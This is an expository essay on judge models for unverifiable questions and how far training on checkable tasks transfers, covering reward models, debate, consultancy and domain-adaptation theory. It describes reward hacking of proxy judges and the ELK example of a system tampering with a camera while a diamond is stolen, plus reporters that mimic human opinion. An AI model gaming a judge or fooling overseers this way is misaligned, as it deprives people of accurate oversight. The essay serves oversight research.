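# Kinds of Unverifiable Question and How Far a Trained Judge's Skill Carries to Each

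## What a judge does and what transfer means

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its answers and adjusting the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from a *judge*, a person or model whose verdict on an answer is used to train another AI system or to select among its outputs. A judge may be a paid annotator who picks the better of two chatbot replies, or a language model that does the same job at a fraction of the cost.

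Nobody can write down a scoring rule for much of what people want from a language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the use of human verdicts in training to this difficulty. Judging is also usually easier than doing. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) gave the example of a buyer who can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one. But he also noted that AI systems take on harder tasks as they progress, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise. For example, a language model might write an entire code base with subtle bugs that a human reviewer would probably miss.

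### Reward models and automatic checks

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so developers usually build a model of them. In Lambert's account of the standard procedure, developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect human preferences between pairs of answers, fit a *reward model* to those preferences, and then train the language model against the reward model's scores. A reward model is thus a model trained on human preferences to give answers a score. In the usual version, which carries the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two scores *r* fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

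P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator picks A.

The score is a *proxy*, an easier measure used in place of the one that matters, and training hard against a proxy can break the correlation between the two. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this for language-model judges that do not reason at length before giving a verdict. As training went on, the systems earned ever higher rewards from the judge used to train them but began to earn lower ones from a separate gold-standard judge.

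Where a program can check the answer, developers can drop the reward model altogether. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* for this method. Training maximises the average value of

v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is the system's answer, and v is the checker's reward: 10 for a correct answer, 0 for any other. The KL term measures how far the system π has drifted from its starting version π_ref, and β sets the price of drifting. The developers used about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, for which a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. The other half were instructions with a constraint that a program can test. For code, the usual checkers are unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should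 do.

Checkers make mistakes too, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) treats their rewards as noisy. The bigger problem is that they can grade only some kinds of answer. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists mathematics, multiple choice and conformity to a data format as things a program can grade. Extending the Indian-language model's reinforcement learning beyond these tasks required training a judge.

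### Where a judge gets its own labels

To train a model as a judge, someone has to mark its verdicts right or wrong. This requires *ground truth*, the correct answer to a question, fixed independently of the judge's opinion. Mathematics and code provide plenty of it because many of their problems are *checkable questions*, whose answers a developer can compare with ground truth without much effort or delay.

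In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained judges on 22,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In the 5,000 mathematics pairs, the worse answer was a model's attempt that did not match the known result. The other 17,000 pairs began as ordinary chat requests, which have no answer key. For these, the researchers had a language model distort each request and answer the distorted version, and they labelled that answer as the worse one. The judge received a reward of 1 for picking the better answer and 0 otherwise.

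This gives every chat pair a label, but the label only shows which reply was written for the original request. Such a training set never pairs a wise reply with a foolish one when both address the request. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a growing body of research that trains judges on automatically checkable rewards. In all of this research, labels are scarce for the tasks where developers need a judge, and where labels are plentiful, a program can often do the scoring instead.

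### Debate and consultancy

A judge can get help from an *oversight game*, a procedure in which AI systems argue or answer questions in front of the judge, whose verdict determines their reward.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate*, in which two systems see a question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge then decides who wins, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can now rule on one narrow point, whether the passport can arrive in time, without surveying every destination. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting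 a lie.

In *consultancy*, one system argues and the judge decides. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, randomly assigned the consultant a side, so that it argued for the wrong answer half the time, and let the judge question it. They designed the game as a worst case of human-feedback training, in which a person deals with a single expert system and cannot tell whether it is being truthful. They acknowledge that an assistant in ordinary use may well be right more than half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore also studied a version in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself choose. They compared both games with a control in which the judge answers the question without help.

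### How to score a judge

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match ground truth. A judge that picks the better of two answers in 80 pairs out of 100 has an accuracy of 80%, while random guessing would get about 50%. The figure depends on how the tester counts. Whitehouse and colleagues tested a small Llama model, not yet trained as a judge, on a benchmark of difficult answer pairs. It was right 67.4% of the time with the answers in one order and 42.3% with the order reversed. It was right in both orders for only 32.3% of the pairs.

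Many judges return a score instead of a verdict, and researchers often evaluate these judges by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose a judge gives two correct answers 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

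AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all four scores leaves it at 0.75, even though a 0.9 becomes a 0.45. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a judge gives 80% to each of ten answers and eight turn out to be correct, it is calibrated on those ten; if only six are, it is overconfident. A calibrated judge can still be useless. If half the proposed answers in a set are correct, a judge that says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

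Some scoring rules reward calibration and discrimination together. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A judge who gives a claim 80% scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. Michael and colleagues scored their human judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they placed on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who puts 90% on the right answer loses 0.15 points, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer loses 3.32. A judge gets the best expected score under either rule by reporting its real degree of belief.

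### What counts as transfer

*Transfer* is the change in a judge's performance on one kind of question caused by training on another. If a judge gets 62% of medical questions right, trains only on mathematics, and then gets 70% of comparable medical questions right, the transfer is 8 percentage points. Measuring transfer requires the score from before training, because the judge might have scored 70% all along. Transfer can also be negative.

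Published work often uses a different baseline. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on another. In all six directions tested, the main probe's AUROC was between 0.04 and 0.27 lower than when it was fitted on the target set itself. A probe could lose that much and still be more useful than no probe, but in five of the six directions it did worse than the judge's own stated probability, which needs no probe. The loss is notable because both sets are mathematics, though the models' numerical precision and the permitted length of answers also differed between the sets, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

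*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports better results with probes that predict whether a judge will reverse its verdict when the two answers swap places. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.685 and 0.853 when trained on one judging benchmark and applied unchanged to another. But a tester can check for a reversal on any question by swapping the answers and asking again, which makes consistency much easier to track across subjects than correctness.

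A judge getting better at ruling on new questions is different from a system trained with rewards getting better at new tasks. Evidence for one is at best indirect evidence for the other, and studies often measure only the trained system.

Whitehouse and colleagues found that training raised their large judge's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on answer pairs with a checkable correct answer, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs labelled by human preference. Their small judge gained about 4 points on both kinds of pair. Because the training set mixed mathematics with chat, these figures don't show how much the mathematics alone contributed.

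*Tulu 3* measured the system being trained, and a program took the judge's place in scoring its answers. Training with verifiable rewards raised the smaller model's score on grade-school mathematics, one of the skills it had practised, from 84.3% to 87.6%. Its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. These results are evidence of how far a practised skill spreads in a system that answers questions, but they don't measure judging.

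The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that, during training, also acts as a critic and ranks its own answers to open-ended requests such as creative writing. The developers keep updating this critic on tasks with verifiable rewards, and they describe the process as transfer learning that grounds its subjective judgments in verifiable data. The report credits this procedure with improvements in creative writing, among other things. These are gains in the trained model, and they could have sources other than transfer, since the critic also learned from preference data and uses written rubrics. A direct test of transfer would train the critic with and without the verifiable tasks and compare its verdicts on writing.

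A judge can also do acceptably on its own test and still train a system badly. The Indian-language developers had compared their judge with model-generated labels but had not validated it against human speakers' preferences. When they used it to train a model, the share of English-output tasks answered in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, because the model often copied the source text.

Debate experiments provide even less direct evidence. Kenton and colleagues prompted their debaters rather than training them, so their results show how well a judge decides with help, but not what a system would learn from the judge's verdicts. They also suspect that the debate format handicapped their judges. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to answer questions directly, and weighing two opposed arguments is a less familiar task even when the subject is the same.

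All of these measurements require marked answers in the target domain. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that nobody can directly measure generalisation on a task where nobody can evaluate performance. In the medical example, both the 62% and the 70% came from questions with an answer key, and we couldn't calculate the difference without it.

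### One judge, four questions

Take a single judge, a language model trained on mathematics and code. On fresh problems of both sorts it is right 90% of the time and well calibrated. It can hear a debate or question a consultant, and at the end it returns a probability. How much its record is worth may differ for each of these questions:

1. Does a program of two million lines contain a flaw that an attacker could exploit? A large enough team of auditors could find out, at a price few owners would pay.
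2. Does a new treatment improve patients' survival over fifteen years? The first patients enrolled last spring.
3. Will AI raise unemployment above 10% by 2035? Informed people look at the same statistics and disagree about which earlier technologies make a fair comparison.
4. Is an experiment that causes animals pain justified if its results would be useful? Two people can agree on every fact about the experiment and still give opposite answers.

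## Four ways a question can lack a ready check

Nobody can check today whether a judge's verdict is right on the two-million-line program, the new treatment, AI and unemployment, or the animal experiment. The reasons differ, and we can tell them apart with four tests, applied in order until the answer to one is yes.

1. Would money settle the question now? Then it is a *costly question*, one that somebody could settle today at a price too high to pay routinely.
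2. Would waiting settle it, by a rule that people accept beforehand? Then it is a *delayed question*. Everyone agrees how to settle it, and only time will bring the answer.
3. Do informed people who have seen the same evidence still disagree about the odds? Then it is a *contested forecast*, a question about future facts on which people stay divided because they dispute the models, the comparison cases or the weight of the evidence.
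4. Would people disagree even if they knew every fact? Then it is a *value question*, about what is good, right or preferable. People dispute the standard of correctness for such questions, and there may not be one.

A judge is easier to test when the yes comes early. A tester who can pay for the answer can mark the judge soon, and one who has to wait for the answer can at least mark it eventually.

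### Sorting the four questions

The program's owner could hire auditors now. If one of them breaks in, the program has a flaw, and anyone can rerun the attack to confirm it. If they all fail, a better team might still have succeeded. Paying for an audit therefore settles the question only to the standard a careful owner would accept, but that is enough to classify the question as costly to check.

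A question is delayed when we know how to check the answer but must wait for the evidence. For example, if patients enrolled in a trial last spring, no amount of money can produce their fifteen-year survival figures today. But the doctors running the trial can write down now which deaths they will count and how large a difference they will call an improvement, and in fifteen years they can answer the question from the records.

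The forecast about AI and unemployment is contested, though it resembles a delayed question because statisticians will have published the 2035 rate by the end of 2036. They won't have published what the rate would have been without AI. The medical trial has a control group for this purpose, but no country can run a second economy for comparison. People may therefore still disagree about what caused the 2035 rate after they know what it was.

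If we drop AI from the question and ask only whether unemployment will pass 10% by 2035, the question becomes delayed. The same people might disagree just as widely about the odds until then, but they will eventually learn from a published number who was closer. But a rule that settles a forecast only in 2100 doesn't help someone who has to decide next year whether to trust a judge, so for practical purposes that forecast fails the second test.

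The animal experiment raises a value question because people disagree about whether the help to patients justifies the pain. The question has no price, settlement date or odds to dispute. The fourth test is hard to apply in practice, since nobody knows every fact, and a disagreement that sounds moral may rest on different guesses about how much a mouse suffers.

For a few questions, all four answers are no. One example is what a king was thinking when he signed a treaty, if he left no letters. The question has a true answer, and historians might even agree on how likely each possible answer is, but the evidence is gone, so no one could ever find out whether a judge was right.

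### Checks too dangerous to run

Some checks are quick and affordable but too dangerous to run. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. The most direct way to learn whether a drug works is to give it to patients, but they may die if it fails. An experiment in a petri dish harms nobody, but its result may not carry over to the human body.

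Some fields have useful steps between a safe, indirect test and a risky, direct one. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can score it on a pretend portfolio, then on a real one, and then on the value of a whole company it builds by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback but carries more financial and legal risk, and even an irresponsible company would probably learn something before it got into serious trouble. Griffin suspects that research on keeping a superintelligent AI under control may have no such steps. The direct test would be to deploy the system and see whether a catastrophe followed. The safe substitute, asking people whether the research looks good, may reward research that only looks good.

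Unsafe checks don't fit the first test neatly, because the answer is in a sense available now, but only by sacrificing lives. An owner who can't afford to audit every program can still pay for ten audits and use the results to grade a judge, but nobody can cause ten catastrophes for that purpose. Medicine partly avoids this problem because doctors can start with a few volunteers and stop early. Where even one trial could do unlimited harm, a tester has no known answers to grade the judge against, however clear the question is.

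### What earlier classifications merge

Several writers have divided tasks by how easily people can check them, mostly to predict what AI systems will learn to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- everyone agrees which solutions are good;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
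- the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- solutions can be ranked by degree, as well as passed or failed.

Under Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons has all five of the properties that Wei says make a task verifiable.

This list groups an audit with a fifteen-year trial because both are slow ways to check an answer. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a general population. Wei points out that preparation can make some checks quick, as when an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark or good test cases save a reviewer from reading the code. More auditors would similarly speed up the audit, but no preparation can shorten the fifteen years that the trial must follow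 its patients.

Delay also limits how many examples there are to learn from. Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that a business strategy eventually makes money or doesn't, but that such results are slow to arrive and can be scarce. Still, a business plan becomes easier to check with time, while a claim that some research programme rests on a confused idea may be just as hard to check in ten years.

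Bowkis and colleagues follow Leike in placing tasks on a spectrum from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. Crisp tasks have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as they do about a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks have criteria that are harder to specify, and reasonable experts may differ. People still judge some fuzzy tasks well. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, though it is hard to say exactly what makes the answer correct. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task *hard to supervise* when human judgement of it is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without evidence for it. They gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

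The bus example shows that people can judge well without being able to state a standard, which the four tests don't make clear. But the spectrum has no natural place for the program audit, where the criterion is clear (an attacker can get in or can't) but most owners still can't check whether it is met. *Benchmarking Real Work* covers both difficulties by calling a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, whether because the goal is unclear or because nobody can easily tell if it has been reached.

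Disputes about facts and disputes about values are also usually grouped together. Neither meets Wei's requirement that everyone agree on which solutions are good. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they score results with a metric. In normal science, experiments and formal methods help to settle arguments. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith considers the human record of evaluating such work fairly weak, because disagreements persist. The grouping suits his aim of finding where automated research is most likely to go wrong unnoticed. Someone testing judges would want to split it, because some predictions about the future can eventually be checked against what happened, but a dispute over the moral standing of animals can't.

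Another reason "hard to supervise" is difficult to apply to values is that calling human judgement flawed requires a correct answer that it misses. The question about the aether had a correct answer, but the question about the animal experiment may not have one.

The fuzzy tasks that researchers can study may also be unrepresentative. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If so, methods that help a judge reason could look useless on the labelled tasks but still be useful on others, where there would be no labels to show it.

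### Splitting a policy question

Most questions that people care about mix the four kinds. Suppose a city council wants to know whether it should charge cars to enter the centre. The question has at least these parts:

| Part of the question | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How many of today's drivers could make the same trip by bus? | Costly | A detailed survey of every driver |
| Will the number of cars entering fall by 15% within two years? | Delayed | Traffic counters, in two years |
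| Will the charge reduce trade in the centre's shops over twenty years? | Contested | No agreed method, since nobody will see the same shops without the charge |
| Is it fair to charge a night cleaner as much as a lawyer? | Value | No further fact about either of them |

A judge with an excellent record on traffic forecasts hasn't shown that it can assess fairness, but its verdict on the whole policy depends on both. If the council records only the final yes or no, it can't tell whether the judge made a mistake or, if so, in which part.

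Splitting the question helps only if someone can combine the answers to its parts. Bowkis and colleagues warn that pieces of evidence often share assumptions, so their errors are correlated. Suppose the judge gives an 80% chance that traffic will fall enough and an 80% chance that the shops will be fine. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 64%. If both depend on how many drivers switch to the bus, it could be as high as 80%. If the drivers who stay away are the shops' best customers, it could be as low as 60%. The judge could be well calibrated on each part and still give the council the wrong probability that the policy will achieve both.

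### Taste as a mild value question

Which of two short stories is better written is a value question by the fourth test, because two readers can know everything about both stories and still prefer different ones. Neither paying for a longer investigation nor waiting will settle it.

Judging writing is a mild case, because readers agree on a good deal. Most can tell clumsy prose from competent prose, and Bowkis and colleagues count writing among the fuzzy tasks that are easy to supervise, since people can give a reliable training signal for it. Disagreement also matters less. If a magazine's editor wants stories that its readers will enjoy, the question becomes a factual one about their preferences, which a survey with a few hundred replies can answer.

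A survey won't do the same for the animal experiment. If 70% of people approve of it, that doesn't show that the other 30% are mistaken, and they may reply that majorities have approved of terrible things. So a judge that learns to predict readers' tastes has learned something useful about writing, but its success is weak evidence that it can judge moral questions, where popularity is only one of several candidate standards.

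### Questions that change kind

In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said that problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, were too hard for AI to solve in real time. Part of the difficulty was marking the long proofs that reinforcement learning would require. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*. Checking whether such a proof was correct was expensive. Soon afterwards OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard. Three former Olympiad winners had marked its proofs by hand.

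Proof checkers have since reduced the work of checking a proof. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians or AI systems can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI obtained an AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how long a wave can stay sharply focused. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026).

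The same outlet reports that on 16 October an OpenAI system disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, again with a Lean version a day later. The hypothesis set a limit on how fast any algorithm could solve a basic problem in logic. Researchers had long believed it, and hundreds of papers relied on it. Anyone who graded a judge against expert opinion in September would have rewarded the wrong answer. The case also shows how uncertain the first test can be, because nobody could have known that money could settle the question until an answer existed.

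Lean checks that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves what they wanted. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team examined OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean code did not match the written paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Checking that the Lean version states the intended result is still far less work than checking the mathematics. In the release described by noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader checking the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

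Mathematicians also want to know more about a proof than whether it is correct. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. People still have to judge whether a proof contains an idea worth learning, and proof checkers have not reduced the effort this takes.

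Questions change kind in other ways too. A delayed question becomes checkable when its date arrives. Carlsmith notes that some ideas about deceptive AI, once theoretical, became testable by experiment as AI systems improved. Progress can also reveal that a check was possible all along. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to twelve models released over three years. The oldest models produced nothing close enough to a correct reproduction for anyone to mark, so people could easily have taken the task for an unverifiable one back then.

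Questions can also become harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues expect that as AI systems improve, they will design more elaborate experiments that are harder for people to evaluate. A check that now takes one reviewer an afternoon may then take a team several months.

Some questions seem to become checkable only because an easier question has replaced them. Leike suggests that researchers could write a rubric for work that is hard to measure, train a system on it, and keep revising the rubric until it is difficult to game. The score would be easy to check. But the rubric is a proxy, and it would be as hard as before to judge whether a high score means good research.

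### One scale or four kinds

If questions can move so easily between kinds, the boundaries may be artificial. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, treats verifiability as a matter of degree, with more verifiable tasks being easier to automate. For tasks that aren't verifiable, developers have to rely on generalisation or on weaker methods such as imitation. Wei's law also uses a single scale. On this view, costly, delayed, contested and value questions differ only in how verifiable they are.

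One scale may be enough to predict which jobs AI will learn next. Degree also matters within each kind, since an audit can cost a thousand dollars or ten million, and a forecast can take a week or a century to settle. The line between delayed and contested questions is especially blurred, because people often disagree about the odds of events that time will settle.

But a single scale is a bad guide to improving a judge. Suppose a five-million-dollar audit and the animal experiment are at the same low point on it. If the price of auditing falls by 99%, a tester can start marking the judge's verdicts on programs, but no fall in price would let the tester mark its verdicts on the animal experiment. The two differ in what would count as a mistake by the judge.

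An auditor who breaks into a program that a judge declared safe can prove the judge wrong right away. A delayed question takes longer to check and usually requires more cases. One failed treatment doesn't refute a forecast of 70% success, and only a long run of forecasts whose outcomes are known can test the judge's calibration.

With a contested forecast, the tester may never get that run. If a panel of economists gives a 20% chance that AI will push unemployment above 10% and the judge gives 60%, the gap shows only that they disagree. The tester can fault the judge for misreading the statistics or for giving probabilities that contradict each other, but can't treat the panel's figure as the truth, since experts agreed far more on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and were still wrong.

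On the animal experiment, a judge can get the amount of pain wrong or contradict what it said about a similar case, and a tester can catch both mistakes. But if the judge makes neither mistake and concludes that the experiment is justified, half the people who read its reasoning may still disagree, without being able to point to a fact it missed.

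## What theory predicts for each kind

### A limit on errors in a new domain

Suppose a developer trains a judge on mathematics and then uses it on program audits. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the mistakes to expect in cases like this. Their theorem covers any classifier that learns from labelled examples in one domain, the *source*, and then works in another, the *target*. A judge that marks answers right or wrong is a classifier. Apart from a term that shrinks as the samples grow, the limit is

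ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

where h is the judge, ε_S(h) is the share of source questions it gets wrong, and ε_T(h) is the share of target questions it gets wrong. The other two terms depend on the whole family of judges that training could have produced:

- The *divergence* d measures how different the two sets of questions are. Take any two judges in the family and compare how often they disagree with each other in each domain. The largest gap for any pair is ½d.
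- λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single judge in the family could reach.

Suppose the trained judge gets 10% of mathematics problems wrong. The pair of judges whose rate of disagreement differs most between the two kinds of question disagree on 5% of the mathematics problems and 17% of the audit questions, so ½d is 12 points. The best all-round judge gets 2% of the mathematics problems and 4% of the audit questions wrong, so λ is 6 points. The trained judge will then get at most 10 + 12 + 6 = 28% of the audit questions wrong, and it may do much better. If the best all-round judge got 40% of the audit questions wrong instead, λ would be 42 points and the limit would be 64%. That limit gives no assurance on yes-or-no questions, because guessing gets only half of them wrong.

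λ is large when no single rule gives the right answers in both domains. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that learns from some people's email and then works for a new user. It should do well if people broadly agree on what spam is. If the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else throws away, no single filter will suit both, however similar the mail looks.

A tester can estimate d without knowing any right answers by pooling questions from both domains and training a second classifier to tell which domain each came from. This classifier must be flexible enough to capture any pattern of disagreement between two judges. If it does no better than chance, d is close to zero. If it is always right, ½d is 100 points, which makes the limit useless.

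A language model can easily distinguish a mathematics problem from a question about animal experiments. For judges this flexible, the theorem probably guarantees nothing about any of the four kinds. Transfer may still succeed, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. The theorem still helps separate what a tester can find out from what the tester has to assume.

A better training method can't remove the need for a small λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives essentially this example. Questions lie close together along a line, and the right answer is "no" for every odd-numbered question and "yes" for every even-numbered one. Every judge in the family has a single cut-off, answering "yes" below it and "no" above it. Training uses the odd questions and testing uses the even ones.

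The two sets are almost indistinguishable to these judges, so d is tiny. One judge in the family makes no mistakes on the odd questions, and another makes none on the even ones. But the judge that learns from the odd questions answers "no" nearly everywhere and gets nearly all the even ones wrong. The paper proves that without labelled target examples, no learning method can guarantee success unless the two sets of questions are similar and a single judge does well on both. It also shows that a common remedy, giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target, can help greatly on one task and do serious harm on another that looks identical in the training data.

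### Which terms a tester can estimate

The source error is easy to measure, and estimating d requires only a sample of questions, which is available for all four kinds. The kinds differ in λ and the target error.

For costly questions, a tester can pay for audits that supply the missing information. Any judge that does well on both the mathematics and the audits puts a ceiling on λ. But the tester can also use those audits to measure the trained judge's error directly, without the theorem. The theorem's bound is useful when the audited programs differ from the ones that matter. For example, if the owner could only afford to audit small programs, these become the source and the large programs become the target.

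For delayed questions, a tester can use older cases whose answers are now known, for example by measuring how well a judge predicts the results of treatments that began fifteen years ago. The tester can also check whether the descriptions of today's trials look similar to those of the older ones. But until the new results arrive, the tester can't know whether the signs that predicted success then still do, and λ is large if they don't.

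Contested forecasts that time will settle also have a target error, but a handful of outcomes is too few to estimate it. Disputes about what would have happened without AI never get a label. A tester might use an expert panel's opinion as the label instead, but the target error would then be how often the judge disagrees with the panel, and a small λ would mean only that one judge could both solve mathematics problems and imitate the panel.

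For value questions, the target error and λ are undefined until someone chooses a standard of correctness. The same judge might get 10% of cases wrong if the standard is majority opinion and 40% wrong if the standard forbids all avoidable pain. We can measure the error once we choose a standard, but we can't use that measurement to show that we chose the right one.

### Reporting the truth or predicting opinion

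Two judges can have the same perfect record on checkable questions and still have learned different things. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this using the example of an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. But the video might look good because the plan tampers with the camera while a thief takes the diamond.

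To predict the video correctly, the system must have worked out somewhere that the camera would stop showing the real room. Researchers would therefore like to train an extra part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can only train it on plans simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training:

- A *direct translator* converts the system's own picture of events into human terms. If the system keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports that it is in the vault or in a robber's bag.
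- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

On simple plans, the translator and the simulator give the same answers and earn the same training score. On a complicated plan that fools people, only the translator reports the theft. If the people who labelled the training set made mistakes, the simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation is the most natural solution, since the system has already worked out what is going on. They don't claim that training will produce the simulator. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method with a plausible way to fail.

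Some simple fixes don't meet this standard. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are more sensitive to changes in the system's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state to choose randomly among events a person would think consistent with the video. Its answers would vary more without being any more truthful.

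A judge of other systems' answers could learn to report which answer is correct or to predict which one people would prefer. Labels from a program help to separate the two. If a flawed proof convinces most mathematicians but a proof checker rejects it, a judge that predicts mathematicians' opinions will get it wrong, and training will penalize the error. Even if a developer collects many such examples, the judge might learn to predict the checker's verdict where there is a checker and people's preferences everywhere else. This strategy matches every checkable label, and its errors occur only on questions where the developer has no labels to reveal them.

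The two judges would disagree in different ways on the four questions. If the two-million-line program has a flaw that competent reviewers usually miss, the truth-reporting judge calls it unsafe and the opinion-predicting judge calls it safe. A thorough audit would show which was right. On the new treatment, the opinion-predicting judge repeats most doctors' current forecast, including any excess optimism. Detecting that pattern would take many trials and many years.

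Informed people disagree about AI's effect on unemployment, so an opinion-predicting judge has to predict the opinion of a particular group. If it repeats one panel's estimate and the truth-reporting judge gives a different one, a single unemployment figure can't show which estimate was better founded.

On the animal experiment, even the distinction between the two judges depends on a philosophical view. If moral truth is independent of what anyone thinks, the judges can differ, but we have no agreed way to tell which is right. If the right answer is whatever people would conclude after learning all the facts and reflecting for long enough, then reporting the truth also means predicting an opinion, though this still differs from predicting what an annotator will click after thirty seconds.

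### The last step of a debate

In the holiday debate, the two sides narrowed their dispute to one point that the judge could check. Irving and colleagues show how far this narrowing can go with a debate over how many primes there are below 1,000. The answer is 168, but one debater, Alice, claims 169.

The rules also require Alice to give the count for the lower half of the range. She correctly says 95, which commits her to 74 primes in the upper half, where there are 73. The other debater, Bob, challenges the upper half, and Alice has to split that in two. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and Alice is committed to the claim that 961 is prime. The judge divides 961 by 31, gets 31, and rules against her without ever having to count the primes.

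Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can check a solution to any problem in the class NP if the solution comes with a short proof. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

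The judge also needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation made of logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. With about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means. Three more bits give the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, which is enough to check whether Alice made a mistake at that gate. In general, the judge reads log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

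*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) applies this idea to plans in ordinary language. One debater works through a plan, justifying each step. The other stops the process at a step it claims is wrong, and a human decides whether it is. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of this type treat the human judgements as defining what is correct. A proof that debate works therefore assumes that the disputed step has a right answer and that the judge finds it. How far this assumption holds varies between the four kinds of question.

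**Costly questions.** A dispute over one of these questions often ends at a fact that somebody can look up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The programmer traces through the function, and the dispute moves to a library that the function calls, then to the library's documentation, and finally to which version of the library is running. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

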